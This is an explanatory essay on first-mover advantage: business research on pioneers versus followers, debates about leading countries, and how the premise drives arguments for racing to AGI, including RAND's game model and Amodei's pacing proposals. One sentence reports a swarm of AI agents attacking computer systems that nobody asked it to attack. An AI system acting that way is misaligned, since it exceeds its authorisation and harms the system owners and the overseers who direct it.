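# First-mover advantage and its use in arguments about the AI race

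## What first-mover advantage is and how it is supposed to work

First-mover advantage is the benefit a firm gets from entering a new market before its rivals. The idea comes from business strategy. According to *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs* in UCLA Anderson Review, business schools and consultants promoted it in the 1970s and early 1980s, teaching that the first firm in a market would win share, lock in customers and leave everyone else to catch up. The phrase now also appears in arguments that a country or laboratory must reach advanced artificial intelligence first.

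Much of what scholars mean by "first-mover advantage" goes back to Marvin Lieberman, who worked on strategy and industrial economics, and David Montgomery, who worked on marketing. Over lunch in the summer of 1986, when both were at Stanford, they found that they meant different things by the term. Lieberman asked colleagues at another university and got a still wider range of answers, as Lieberman and Montgomery (1998) recall in *First-Mover (Dis)Advantages*. They tried to bring order to the subject by reviewing the existing research in *First-Mover Advantages* (1988), and *Entry Timing Advantages*, a later survey, calls their classification of the causes the most widely accepted. Ten years after their review, they still worried that the concept "may be too general and definitionally elusive to be useful."

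A first mover, or pioneer, is the first firm to sell a new kind of product, even if someone else invented it or built the first working model. Even under this definition, people disagree about who came first. *First-mover/pioneer strategies* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 2012) calls Amazon, founded in 1994, the pioneer of internet retailing. But *Creating new radical markets* (Markides and Geroski) points out that Charles Stack, a bookseller in Ohio, had started an online bookstore in 1991. Similarly, *Why the last shall be first and the first shall fade away* (Kay, 1998) identifies Chux, not Pampers, as the first disposable diaper. Some disputes depend on where one market ends and the next begins. Xerox, for example, was late to copying machines in general but first to copying on plain paper.

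A first-mover advantage can take the form of profit, market share or survival. Profit matters most to a firm, but most studies measure market share because it is the easiest of the three to observe. The term also implies causation, because a benefit counts as a first-mover advantage only if the same firm would have done worse by entering later. If a firm both entered first and prospered only because of its excellent engineers, its timing did not cause its success.

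### Moving first in a game, striking first in war

Game theorists use nearly the same term for the advantage a player can gain by committing to a choice before a rival does. Suppose two firms sell identical bottled water that costs nothing to produce, and the price is 120 minus the total number of bottles they sell. If they choose their quantities at the same time, each sells 40 bottles at a price of 40 and earns 1,600. If one firm chooses first and the other sees its choice, the first does best by selling 60 bottles and the second does best by responding with 30. The price falls to 30, and the firms earn 1,800 and 900. The first firm has no better technology and no loyal customers. It earns more because it cannot take back its choice, so its rival has to adjust. In other games, moving first is a disadvantage, as in rock-paper-scissors, where a player who shows a hand first loses.

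Striking first in war gives a third kind of advantage, which comes from damaging the rival. An attacker who destroys the enemy's missiles or aircraft on the ground faces a weaker reply, and if both sides know this, each has a reason to attack out of fear that the other will. When a firm pioneers a product, its rivals keep their factories and engineers, and they can buy the product and take it apart. Showing that one of these three advantages exists therefore does not show that either of the others does.

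### Where the advantage could come from

Lieberman and Montgomery named three sources of advantage in 1988 and later added a fourth. They regard each as something a pioneer may or may not manage to exploit, and they advise suspicion whenever someone claims a first-mover advantage without naming the mechanism.

Technological leadership is the first source on their list. A firm that starts early will, for a while, have made more units than anyone else, and its costs fall with practice as workers get faster and engineers remove faults from the process, an effect called the learning curve. The leader can then undercut a follower, or charge the same price and spend the difference on research. Samsung did something close to this in memory chips. It entered each new generation of chip before its rivals, sold at high prices while it had few competitors, and put the profits into the next generation.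 Samsung is an imperfect example, though, because it adopted this strategy only after it had spent heavily to build its skills and had become the market leader.

Patents are another way to keep a technological lead, but their effectiveness varies greatly by industry. *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development*, by Levin, Klevorick and colleagues, cites studies of aircraft and semiconductors in which firms kept the returns from their research mainly through lead time and the learning curve. Their own survey of companies similarly found that learning and lead time typically mattered more than patents.

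The second source is pre-emption, which means taking a scarce asset before others can. If a town has only enough shoppers for one large discount store, the first chain to build there covers its costs. A second chain can see that two stores would split the trade and both lose money, so it stays away, even if it runs better stores. A firm can also pre-empt rivals by being first to secure ore deposits or a place in buyers' minds. Beefeater was the first brand to establish a premium segment for gin in the United States, while Gordon's was the pioneer in Britain. In Trondheim, Norway, researchers found that early discount grocers kept an advantage even though the competing chains' stores were much alike.

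Lieberman (2010), in the encyclopedia entry *First mover advantage*, judges that pre-emption appeals in theory but seldom confers a large advantage in practice. One reason is that the seller of a good site or mineral deposit may also see what it will be worth and charge accordingly. Skilled employees are even harder to pre-empt because they can leave.

Buyers' switching costs are the third source of first-mover advantage. A company that has trained its staff on one supplier's software, and bought other products to fit it, will not move to a rival unless the discount is large enough to cover retraining. Sellers also create switching costs on purpose. Under an airline's frequent-flyer program, for example, a traveler who changes airlines gives up progress toward a free ticket. Uncertainty adds to the effect, since a buyer who has found a brand that works has little reason to try an unknown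 one. But switching costs only help a pioneer keep the customers it already has. In a market that is still growing fast, most future customers have not chosen yet, and a follower can compete for them on equal terms.

Network effects, the fourth source, arise when a product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it, with the telephone as the standard example. The pioneer has the first chance to gather users, who then attract other users and partners who want to sell to them. Whether the pioneer benefits depends heavily on compatibility. The American broadcaster CBS developed an early color television system that did not work with existing black-and-white sets or broadcasts, so it could not draw on the existing network of viewers, and it failed. Color television spread only with RCA's later, compatible design. Wang and colleagues, as summarized by Lieberman and Montgomery, found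 that strong network effects help pioneers survive when a new product is compatible with the previous generation but not with its direct competitors, and hurt them when it is compatible with competitors but not with the previous generation.

### A worked example: the learning curve with and without spillover

The learning curve is the easiest of these mechanisms to quantify. If each doubling of a firm's cumulative output x (everything it has made so far) cuts its unit cost by 20%, then unit cost is proportional to x^(−0.322), because 2^(−0.322) is about 0.8.

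Suppose each doubling of cumulative output cuts unit cost by 20%, and the leader has made eight times as many units as the follower. Eight times is three doublings, so the leader's unit cost is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, of the follower's. The leader could then set a price low enough to bankrupt the follower and still earn a good margin.

That result assumes that the follower learns nothing from the leader. Spillover is knowledge or technique that followers get from a leader without paying its full cost. Suppose half of the leader's experience spills over. The follower then has 5 units of experience, its own 1 plus half of the leader's 8. The ratio of the leader's experience to the follower's falls from 8 to 1.6, about two-thirds of a doubling, and the leader's unit cost as a share of the follower's rises to about 86%.

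| Share of the leader's experience that spills over | Follower's effective experience (leader has 8) | Leader's unit cost as a share of the follower's |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 51% |
| 10% | 1.8 | 62% |
| 25% | 3 | 73% |
| 50% | 5 | 86% |

A fixed head start also shrinks in relative terms as both firms produce more, even if nothing spills over. If each firm now makes eight more units, their totals are 16 and 9, and the leader's unit cost is already 83% of the follower's. To preserve the original cost ratio, the leader would have to make eight units for every one the follower makes.

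The numbers in the table are invented, and real spillover is hard to measure. But Lieberman's 1989 study of 39 chemical processing industries suggests that the lower rows are plausible. Learning curves in those industries were strong, but late entrants still got in because the process technology had spread.

### What followers gain

Lieberman and Montgomery also list four disadvantages of going first. The table illustrates one of them, free-riding. The pioneer pays for research, teaches buyers what the product is for, and sometimes builds the infrastructure it needs. Followers use all of this. They hire the pioneer's employees, read its published research, talk to its customers and take apart its products. The economist Edwin Mansfield found in 1981 that imitators could duplicate a patented innovation for about 65% of what it had cost the pioneer, and that they had duplicated 60% of such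 innovations within four years. A follower therefore saves about a third of the pioneer's cost but still has to pay the rest.

Followers also face less uncertainty. A pioneer has to guess which technical approach will work best and what customers will want. In many industries, firms eventually converge on a dominant design, a product format that suits most buyers at a fairly low cost. A firm that enters just as this happens skips the failed experiments. Google entered internet search several years after the pioneers, with better technology, and came to dominate it.

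A pioneer may also lose its lead when technology or demand shifts. Transitron, a semiconductor maker, built its business on germanium and neglected silicon as it replaced germanium. Docutel made the original automatic teller machines, but banks began to need electronic funds transfer, and computer systems took over the market. A patent or a low unit cost gives little protection in such cases because the pioneer's lead is in a product that buyers no longer want.

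Incumbent inertia makes such shifts more dangerous for a pioneer. It has money tied up in plants that suit the old product. It may hesitate to launch a better product that would take sales from the old one, while a new entrant has no such sales to lose. Its organization may also be slow to change. American Viscose, a rayon producer, failed to see that polyester could replace rayon.

The CT scanner, which builds cross-sectional images of the body from X-rays, shows how quickly a pioneer can lose its market. The British company EMI, which had not been a major supplier of diagnostic imaging, placed the first commercial machine in a London hospital in 1972. By 1977 its medical electronics business was highly successful, as Mitchell (1989) describes in *Playing leap-frog with Elephants*. General Electric surpassed EMI's scanner that same year, and EMI left the market in 1979, according to Foss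 (2007) in *Why the Strong May Be Late*.

General Electric was a fast follower in this case, a firm that enters soon after the pioneer and learns from it. Lieberman and Montgomery place this entry after the pioneer has shown that a market exists but before it has had a chance to scale up and consolidate. Large established firms often do well to wait for that moment, because they already have the factories, sales staff and distribution to grow quickly once the direction is clear. Most start-ups have none of these, so going first may be their best chance. A fast follower has to do research long before it enters, or it will not understand what the pioneer has discovered, and it may still find the market closed.

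Whether it is better to lead or follow depends a good deal on how fast the technology changes. The management scholars Fernando Suarez and Gianvito Lanzolla proposed in 2005 that a lasting advantage is most likely where technology changes slowly, as it did with Scotch tape and sewing machines. Where it changes fast, as with digital cameras, each improvement gives later entrants another opportunity, and a pioneer needs a lot of money just to keep up. Their scheme is qualitative, and they define "slow" and "fast" only loosely. But it implies that rapid progress, which people often give as the reason to hurry, is also a reason to expect that a lead will not last.

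### Why the idea is so easy to believe

Few people who invoke first-mover advantage have all of these mechanisms in mind. They use it as a mental model, a term that Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search engine DuckDuckGo, and Lauren McCann popularize in *Super Thinking* (2019). Sloww's *30 Mental Models from Super Thinking* quotes their definition of mental models as recurring concepts that help a person quickly picture a situation. On The Jordan Harbinger Show, Weinberg called the phrase "a fancy term for concepts," of which the book has about 300.

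*Believing in first mover advantage* (2007) examines why an idea that researchers dispute so much appeals so readily to people outside research. It proposes that the idea fits beliefs people already hold from their culture and their own experience. People know from standing in lines and running races that it helps to be early. Earlier experiments had found that beliefs people form by analogy, or by imagining a scenario, tend to outlast beliefs they form through analysis, which may be why the advice to move first survived so much contrary evidence. This intuitive picture tends to leave out second-mover advantage, which covers the cases in which following works better than going first. Such cases are common. *The Second-Mover Advantage* (Kellogg Insight, 2013) cites a count in which pioneers outdid late movers in only 15 of 50 product categories.

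## What studies of pioneering firms and leading countries found

Few researchers in the 1980s expected late movers to beat pioneers in most markets. Much of their evidence came from PIMS (Profit Impact of Market Strategies), a database of survey answers from businesses in many industries. Pioneers in PIMS averaged a market share of about 30%, compared with 19% for early followers and 13% for late entrants, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *First to Market, First to Fail?* More than 70% of the market leaders in the database were pioneers.

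Glen Urban and colleagues got a similar result in 1986 from a separate database of consumer brands. The second brand to enter a market won 71% as much share as the first, and the third won 58% as much. In a market with only three brands, the pioneer would hold 1/(1 + 0.71 + 0.58), or about 44%. In 1983, the magazine *Advertising Age* reported that 19 of 25 brands that led their categories in 1923 still led them.

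Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, argued that both databases had serious flaws. They covered only businesses that still existed, so pioneers that had gone bankrupt were left out of the average, an error known as survivorship bias. PIMS also relied on one person in each business to say whether it had been "one of the pioneers." Several competitors in the same market could claim that label, and 52% of businesses did. People at a dominant firm might also never have heard of a rival that closed decades earlier. Urban's team, for instance, treated Miller Lite as the first light beer, although Trommer's Red Letter had gone on sale 14 years earlier.

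The *Advertising Age* list has a different problem. It shows that leaders often stay leaders, but most of those leaders had not been first.

### Counting the pioneers that failed

Golder and Tellis tried to avoid these problems by going back to what people wrote when each market was new. They used 450 articles from 25 periodicals, along with 125 books, to find the first firm that sold each product. Older sources can differ greatly from what people remember later. In the 1960s, for example, the magazine *Financial World* described Howard Johnson's, not McDonald's, as a "pioneer in restaurant franchising" and the most fabulous success among restaurant chains.

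The study covered 50 product categories, 36 of them in detail. Of the 36, 17 were fairly recent consumer products, such as microwave ovens, 12 came from the *Advertising Age* list, and Golder and Tellis picked the other seven because each had a famous pioneer. The last two groups should have made pioneers look more successful. A pioneer counted as a failure if it had stopped selling in the category under its original brand name.

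| | Pioneers in PIMS | Pioneers in Golder and Tellis | Early leaders in Golder and Tellis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average market share | About 30% | 10% | 28% |
| Failed | Not counted | 47% | 8% |
| Led the market at the time of the study | Almost half | 11% | 53% |

Golder and Tellis found that 17 of the 36 pioneers they studied had failed and only four still led their markets. In categories that began after the Second World War, the median pioneer kept the lead for five years. Pioneers of durable goods failed 67% of the time, compared with 28% for other goods. Golder and Tellis attribute this difference to faster technological change in durables.

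Golder and Tellis's figures also show how much survivorship bias can matter. The 19 surviving pioneers had an average market share of 19% and the 17 failed pioneers had a share of zero, so the average for all 36 was about 10%. A survey of only the survivors would have reported 19%. Leaving out the failures therefore explains 9 of the 20 percentage points between the PIMS figure and theirs. They think the rest probably comes from firms in the older databases that were not really pioneers.

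Many of those firms may have been what Golder and Tellis call early leaders, the firms with the largest share of a market when it began to grow quickly. Early leaders entered 13 years after the pioneer on average, or five years after in the postwar categories. Their average share of 28% is close to the figure for pioneers in the PIMS data. Golder and Tellis credit the early leaders' success to spotting an opportunity and committing large resources to it.

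This comparison makes following look safer than it is, because a firm counts as an early leader only after it has beaten everyone else in the market. The last column of the table leaves out followers that entered and failed, just as the first leaves out failed pioneers. The 8% failure rate is therefore a poor guide to a firm's chances if it decides to wait.

The results also depend on how researchers define markets. Lieberman and Montgomery object that Golder and Tellis counted Xerox as a follower because they did not treat plain-paper copiers as a separate market. Changing that one case would raise the share of pioneers still in the lead from 11% to 14%. But Golder and Tellis used broad categories because researchers who can define markets as narrowly as they like can call every leader the pioneer of its own niche, and then no evidence could count against first-mover advantage.

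A fairer test of survival compares pioneers with all early followers, including the unsuccessful ones. Marketing researchers did this for US industrial goods, using old editions of the *Thomas Register of American Manufacturers*, a national buying guide. They followed 167 pioneers and 267 early followers in markets that opened between the 1960s and the 1980s. After five years, 87% of the pioneers and 70% of the followers were still selling the product. After ten years, the figures were 66% and 48%.

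Some of that gap comes from the years when the pioneer had no competitors. If the count begins when the first follower arrives, the ten-year gap falls from 18 percentage points to 7. Followers were most likely to survive if they entered about two years after the pioneer.

This sample has its own survivorship problem, because it includes only markets that lasted at least ten years and so leaves out pioneers whose kind of product never caught on. Golder and Tellis followed pioneers for much longer, in some cases for over a century. Their findings are still compatible with this result, because a pioneer can outlast its first few rivals and then lose the market to a company that enters much later.

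### Market share is not profit

A pioneer can survive, and even hold a large market share, without earning back what it spent to get there. *Meta-Analysis of the Impact of Research Methods on Findings of First-Mover Advantage* (VanderWerf and Mahon, 1997) reviewed 66 tests, 54 of which supported a first-mover advantage, according to *The Role of Industry Dynamics in the Persistence of First Mover Advantages* (Gomez, Lanzolla and Maicas, 2016). Tests that used market share were much more likely to find an advantage than tests that used profit or survival. The same was true of tests that ignored how strong the competing firms were, and of tests on individually selected industries. VanderWerf and Mahon suggest that without any of these practices, researchers would find an advantage no more often than by chance.

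VanderWerf and Mahon, however, found little sign that leaving out failed firms had affected the results. They and Golder and Tellis can both be right, because Golder and Tellis measured the size of pioneers' market shares, while VanderWerf and Mahon looked at whether a test found pioneers ahead of followers. If followers fail about as often as pioneers, leaving out the failures inflates the average for both groups, and pioneers can be ahead whether or not failures are counted.

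Measuring success by market share favors pioneers, partly because the first firm starts with the whole market and rivals need time to take some of it. A firm can also protect its share by cutting prices, which lowers its profit. A study that Lieberman and Montgomery cite found that even in money market mutual funds, which are easy to copy, first movers had an average share of 29%, second movers 19% and third movers 6%. Among foreign investors in China, another study found a small first-mover advantage in market share but little evidence of one in profit.

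*Sustainable Pioneering Advantage?* (Boulding and Christen, 2003) found that pioneers were more profitable than later entrants for about 12 to 14 years and less profitable after that. Pioneers had an advantage with customers, but they also had higher costs, which outweighed that advantage over the long run.

That does not necessarily mean they should have waited, because more than a decade of higher profit can outweigh a long-run disadvantage, at least if the firm survives long enough to earn it. Suppose a pioneer earns $1 million a year more than a later entrant for 13 years, and then $1 million a year less forever. If the firm discounts future money at 10% a year, the early gains are worth about $7.1 million at the start and the later losses about $2.9 million. These numbers are invented, and in a real case the later losses could be larger than the early gains.

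### When being first pays

Some pioneers escape the later decline. Boulding and Christen found that pioneers benefited more than later entrants from patent protection, a strong market position and customers who learn little about the product over time. Pioneers with all three could stay more profitable than later entrants.

The pace of change matters too. Suarez and Lanzolla, whose argument about fast-changing technology came up earlier, also considered how fast the market grows. This gives four situations, which Zawya's *First mover truths* (2005) illustrates with well-known products:

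- **Slow technology, slow market.** A pioneer has the best chance of a lasting lead. Hoover began selling its upright vacuum cleaner in 1908, and by 1930 fewer than 5% of households had bought one. The company had decades to improve the product and find customers.
- **Slow technology, fast market.** A pioneer can keep its lead if it has enough money, factories and sales staff to serve the new customers. Sony still had about 48% of the market for personal stereos ten years after it launched the Walkman.
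- **Fast technology, slow market.** A pioneer faces years of losses while newcomers arrive with better products, so even a brief advantage is unlikely.
- **Fast technology, fast market.** A pioneer may do well for a short time. Netscape made enormous gains for its shareholders with its web browser before Microsoft overtook it.

Golder and Tellis's findings weaken the examples as evidence. They found that Panasonic sold a personal stereo in 1970, nine years before Sony. If they are right, the Walkman shows how well a follower can do in a market where technology changes slowly. *First mover truths* also lists Gillette as a successful first mover in safety razors, but Golder and Tellis found that the Star razor came 27 years earlier.

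Fosfuri, Lanzolla and Suarez (2013), in *Entry-timing strategies*, report that several studies found early entrants struggle to keep an advantage when technology changes fast. One found no first-mover advantage in security software. Competitors have also become quicker to follow. In a study of 46 major product innovations, the average time before a competitor entered fell from almost 33 years around 1900 to 3.4 years for innovations introduced between 1967 and 1986.

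Gomez and colleagues tested the idea by studying 65 mobile phone operators in 19 European countries from 1998 to 2008, as the industry moved from second-generation (2G) to third-generation (3G) networks. This was a useful case because each company's entry date is clear, and the new technology reached every company in a country at about the same time.

In 1999, pioneers' operating profit, before depreciation and some other costs, was 37% of sales, compared with 4% for followers. By 2008 the gap had narrowed from 33 percentage points to 11, because the followers' margin had risen to 28% while the pioneers' had risen only to 39%.

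Other things also changed in those years, so Gomez and colleagues estimated how much of the change was due to 3G. Their model accounts for each company's previous results, which is why its figures are much smaller than the raw gaps. The arrival of 3G cut the pioneers' estimated advantage in profit margin from 4.4 to 1.6 percentage points, but their estimated advantage in market share fell only slightly, from 1.39 to 1.27 points. UCLA Anderson Review overstates these results when it writes that both advantages disappeared.

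A pioneer may also depend on products that other companies make. The machines that print circuits onto computer chips need suitable masks, which carry the pattern, and a light-sensitive coating called resist. Lieberman and Montgomery describe research on several generations of these machines. Companies that were first with a new generation did badly if the masks and resist were not ready, because customers could not yet make good use of the machines.

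### Does going first cause the success?

Pioneers may outperform followers because stronger companies choose to enter early, rather than because entering early helps them. When television was new in the United States, for example, experienced radio manufacturers already knew how to make and sell electronics. They entered sooner than other firms, survived longer and dominated the industry. Fosfuri and colleagues also cite a study of hard-disk makers in which only technologically strong pioneers benefited from entering early. Weak pioneers were less likely to survive than other firms, including late entrants.

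Researchers can try to isolate the effect of pioneering by comparing firms that are alike in other ways. In one study of consumer goods in the PIMS data, pioneers had an average market share of 29%. After the researchers adjusted for product quality, price, advertising and several other factors, the effect of pioneering was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

But this kind of adjustment can remove too much. If a pioneer has a better product because it had more time to improve it, adjusting for quality hides part of the benefit of going first. Without the adjustment, researchers may mistake the effects of skills the firm already had for an effect of entering early. Nobody can observe how the same firm would have done if it had waited.

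Lieberman has followed this research for nearly forty years and now doubts that anyone can fully answer the question. "On balance, first-movers don't do well," he told UCLA Anderson Review in 2026, because so many of them disappear. He thinks researchers still haven't solved the problem of how to count these failed pioneers. But he also thinks that being first is better in some circumstances, and that luck matters more than researchers like to admit.

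Pioneers often seem to have a larger market share than followers for a while, though the gap tends to shrink. The results for profit and survival are mixed, and it is hard to tell how much of any advantage comes from timing. A company needs evidence about its own market to justify a costly rush to be first, because the average pioneer's record is not enough.

### From firms to countries

Historians and political scientists have also debated whether countries benefit from being first. According to a popular view, the country that first adopts a disruptive technology in key industries becomes the dominant economy. In a book review, the IMF (2024) calls this the "leading sectors" theory and credits the historian Paul Kennedy with popularizing it. The usual example is Britain, which overtook its rivals in the First Industrial Revolution after breakthroughs in textiles and iron.

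Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues against this view in the book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. He focuses on general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which have uses in almost every industry. In his account, the country that spreads such a technology most widely through its economy gains the most, even if another country invented it. In an interview with ECIPE (2025), a think tank in Brussels, Ding said that this diffusion was much more central to the history than leadership in sectors such as British cotton or German chemicals.

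Diffusion could matter more than leading a single industry. If one country doubles productivity in an industry that makes up 3% of its economy, its total output rises by about 3%. If another country uses a general-purpose technology to raise productivity by only 10%, but across industries that make up 60% of its economy, its output rises by about 6%, although it may not lead the world in any of them.

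The Second Industrial Revolution, in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, is one of Ding's main cases. Germany led the world in chemicals, especially synthetic dyes. American manufacturers were behind in chemicals, but they used machine tools and interchangeable parts in many industries, from sewing machines to bicycles and later cars. American colleges also trained many mechanical engineers who could apply the new methods. The United States, rather than Germany, replaced Britain as the leading economy.

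Other scholars give invention a larger role. The political scientist Daniel Drezner, quoted in the Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, writes that great powers have historically become dominant through "a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors." Ding studies three industrial revolutions and adds a statistical analysis, as the Elliott School's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* notes, but the disagreement is difficult to settle with so few cases. In the first revolution, Britain both made many of the key inventions and put them to wide use, so its success fits either theory.

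The American case has the same causal problem as the studies of firms. The United States had more people than Germany, a larger home market and plenty of natural resources, so it might have moved ahead even if its factories had been slower to adopt new methods. Ding's argument also allows for some first-mover advantage, since a country that invents a technology has the first chance to spread it. But the German chemical industry is a good reason to doubt that leading in an important technology is enough to make a country the leading economy.

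## How the premise drives arguments for racing to AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all of the mental work that people do. The argument that a country or laboratory should race to build it depends on four claims:

1. Someone will build AGI, so someone will get there first.
2. The first mover's lead will last.
3. A lasting lead in AGI is decisive, because its holder can dominate everyone else.
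4. A country or laboratory should therefore speed up, even though haste makes a catastrophe more likely.

Each claim can be true while the next one is false. EMI was first with the CT scanner but soon lost its lead, and Germany's lead in chemicals did not make it the leading economy. Even if the winner could dominate everyone else, the race might be too dangerous to be worth running.

### Why a lead might be decisive

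The third claim comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who used the term "decisive strategic advantage" in *Superintelligence* (2014) for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to give its holder "complete world domination." *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) explains why supporters of a race expect AGI to provide such a lead. AGI systems could take over most work, and large numbers of them could greatly speed up science and economic growth. The country that controlled them could then turn its economic and technological superiority into military superiority.

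Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose racing but agree that the prospect of domination makes the contest a race. Without that prospect, there is no finish line, and a country that falls behind can catch up later.

Supporters also have an argument for the second claim. AI systems that can do AI research would help build better systems, which would do the research faster still, in a feedback loop known as an intelligence explosion. A head start on an ordinary learning curve matters less over time, but in an intelligence explosion it could grow, because the leader would also improve faster. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in early 2025 that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage." But Murrell (2025) points out in *A Case for Export Controls in the Wake of Deepseek Kerfuffle* that Amodei wrote only that the United States and its allies "might"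 take a long-lasting lead.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) adds two conditions for a decisive military advantage. Military capability would have to jump so quickly that other countries could not keep up with their own projects. The new AI would also have to undermine nuclear deterrence, so that a rival could no longer credibly threaten to retaliate.

### How the argument took hold in Washington

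According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, policymakers in Washington were at first concerned, in 2021 and 2022, with preventing the misuse of advanced AI in general. They then turned to China, fearing that it would gain "unspecified advantages" if it reached AGI first. They came to favor helping American companies pursue AGI while slowing China down, and in October 2022 the government imposed sweeping export controls.

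Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for a race in June 2024. Describing superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people, he wrote that "those who have it will wield complete dominance over those who don't." Later that year, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission advised Congress to fund a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. In July 2025, the White House put "Winning the Race" in the title of its AI Action Plan.

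Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) reported that American leaders in government and business agreed in September that the country had to win the AI race with China. It was less clear what winning meant, and White House adviser Sriram Krishnan said the country needed a "metric for winning."

Officials' language grew stronger in 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China pulled away on AI, "then nothing else would matter," according to *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI Race* (2026). President Trump said "whoever wins AI wins," as Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar (2026) reported in *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation*.

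Such statements assume the second and third claims. *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026) reports that in June 2026 David Sacks, the former White House "AI czar," put the American lead at only six to nine months and warned that the country could lose it through overregulation. A lead of that size had not let the United States dominate China, so the argument depends on a future lead being worth far more than the present one.

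An argument for racing to AGI needs to specify what kind of lead matters. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) points out that one country might have the best model for mathematics while another uses AI in more factories. Military drones require minerals, factories and trained people as well as good software. Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks supporters of a race have not explained how a small lead in AI models would become military domination.

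### Slowing down without giving up the lead

Someone can accept the first three claims and still want to slow down. Amodei (2026) argued for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, mainly because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked it to attack.

Amodei proposed three steps:

- Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have.
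- Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress.
- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

The proposal still rests on the premise that the United States must stay ahead. In a passage that Bauschard discusses, Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead Chinese projects. He warns that those projects might lose control of their AI or, if they kept control, could "militarily dominate democracies."

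On this view, the size of the lead limits how much time companies can spend on safety. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but that is longer than the lead Sacks described. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years, and so would probably require an agreement with China. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) is more optimistic, because the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China and could use it to make up for lost time.

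Laboratories have their own reason to stay near the front of the race. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that a careful developer can make the whole industry safer. Other companies can adopt the safety methods it publishes, and they may copy its practices to compete for staff. Amodei says that the leading company has the most influence of this kind but that others have some too, so a laboratory doesn't need a decisive advantage, or even first place, to have it.

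Amodei's evidence comes from recruiting. When several people told other companies that they had chosen Anthropic because of a particular practice, those companies almost always became more interested in that practice. This is plausible, but it doesn't show whether the benefit outweighs the harm, and Amodei acknowledges that being ahead "also accelerates the field." Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic is winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The company therefore has a financial reason to believe that careful companies should lead.

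### RAND's two-country game

The fourth claim, that a country should speed up despite the risk, depends on a comparison of the harms and benefits. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for the American research organization RAND, uses a simple game to make this comparison.

Two countries each choose a normal pace or an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. Neither knows what the other will choose. The first to develop AGI receives a payoff of A, and the second, which can still adopt the technology, receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other is first with probability x, which is below 0.5. Acceleration by either country reduces both countries' payoffs by c, which represents dangers such as uncontrolled AI or war.

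If a country expects its rival to hold back, accelerating raises its own chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x. That is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B), but the country also loses c. If it expects its rival to accelerate, it will lose c whatever it does, so accelerating brings the same gain with no additional loss. Accelerating is therefore the better choice in both cases whenever (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c.

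The table shows three examples with invented numbers. In all of them, x is 0.3 and c is 1.

| | A = 10, B = 2 | A = 10, B = 8 | A = 8, B = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 6 each | 9 each | 9 each |
| Only one accelerates: payoff to that country | 6.6 | 8.4 | 7.6 |
| Only one accelerates: payoff to the other country | 3.4 | 7.6 | 8.4 |
| Both accelerate | 5 each | 8 each | 8 each |

With A = 10 and B = 2, the gain from accelerating is 0.2 × 8, or 1.6, which is more than the cost of 1. So both countries accelerate and end up with 5 each, although they would have had 6 each if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off.

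If B rises to 8, the gain falls to 0.4. A country now does better to hold back if it expects its rival to hold back, but it still does better to accelerate if it expects its rival to accelerate. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both stable. Game theorists call this a coordination game.

The last column extends RAND's model to a second-mover advantage, which Abraham and colleagues mention as a possibility but do not work out. With A = 8 and B = 10, holding back is the better choice whatever the rival does. The danger is the same in all three columns, so changing the value of being first is enough to take the two countries from being trapped in a race to both preferring to hold back.

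The game assumes the first claim, because in it one country is certain to develop AGI. It combines the second and third claims in a single number, A − B. Anyone who uses the game to argue for racing still needs evidence that this number is large.

RAND's game also assumes that a second racer adds no danger, so c stays the same and a country always responds to a racing rival by racing. If a second racer instead raised c from 1 to 3 in the first example, a country with a racing rival would get 3 by joining the race but still get 3.4 by holding back.

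Abraham and colleagues also study a version with many rounds, in which AGI may arrive in any round and countries earn something from AI until it does. In the first example, racing is better than restraint by 0.6 if AGI arrives. If the chance of its arriving in a round is 10%, restraint is still stable as long as it earns at least 0.07 more per round than racing does. If the chance is 50%, restraint has to earn at least 0.6 more. A distant AGI therefore makes cooperation easier if restraint earns more than racing in the meantime, but harder if it earns less.

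### How large would the lead have to be?

A country could reach AGI first without being far enough ahead to dominate others. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI progress as a series of numbered levels. A country with level 30 AI might overpower a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. If progress is fairly continuous, the size of the lead matters more than who reaches a particular level first.

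A large lead may be hard to keep because rivals can steal the leader's models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a scale of five security levels, of which only the highest can stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. They put AI companies at level two or three. A rival that stole a finished model would still need the skill and computers to use it, but it would avoid much of the cost of catching up.

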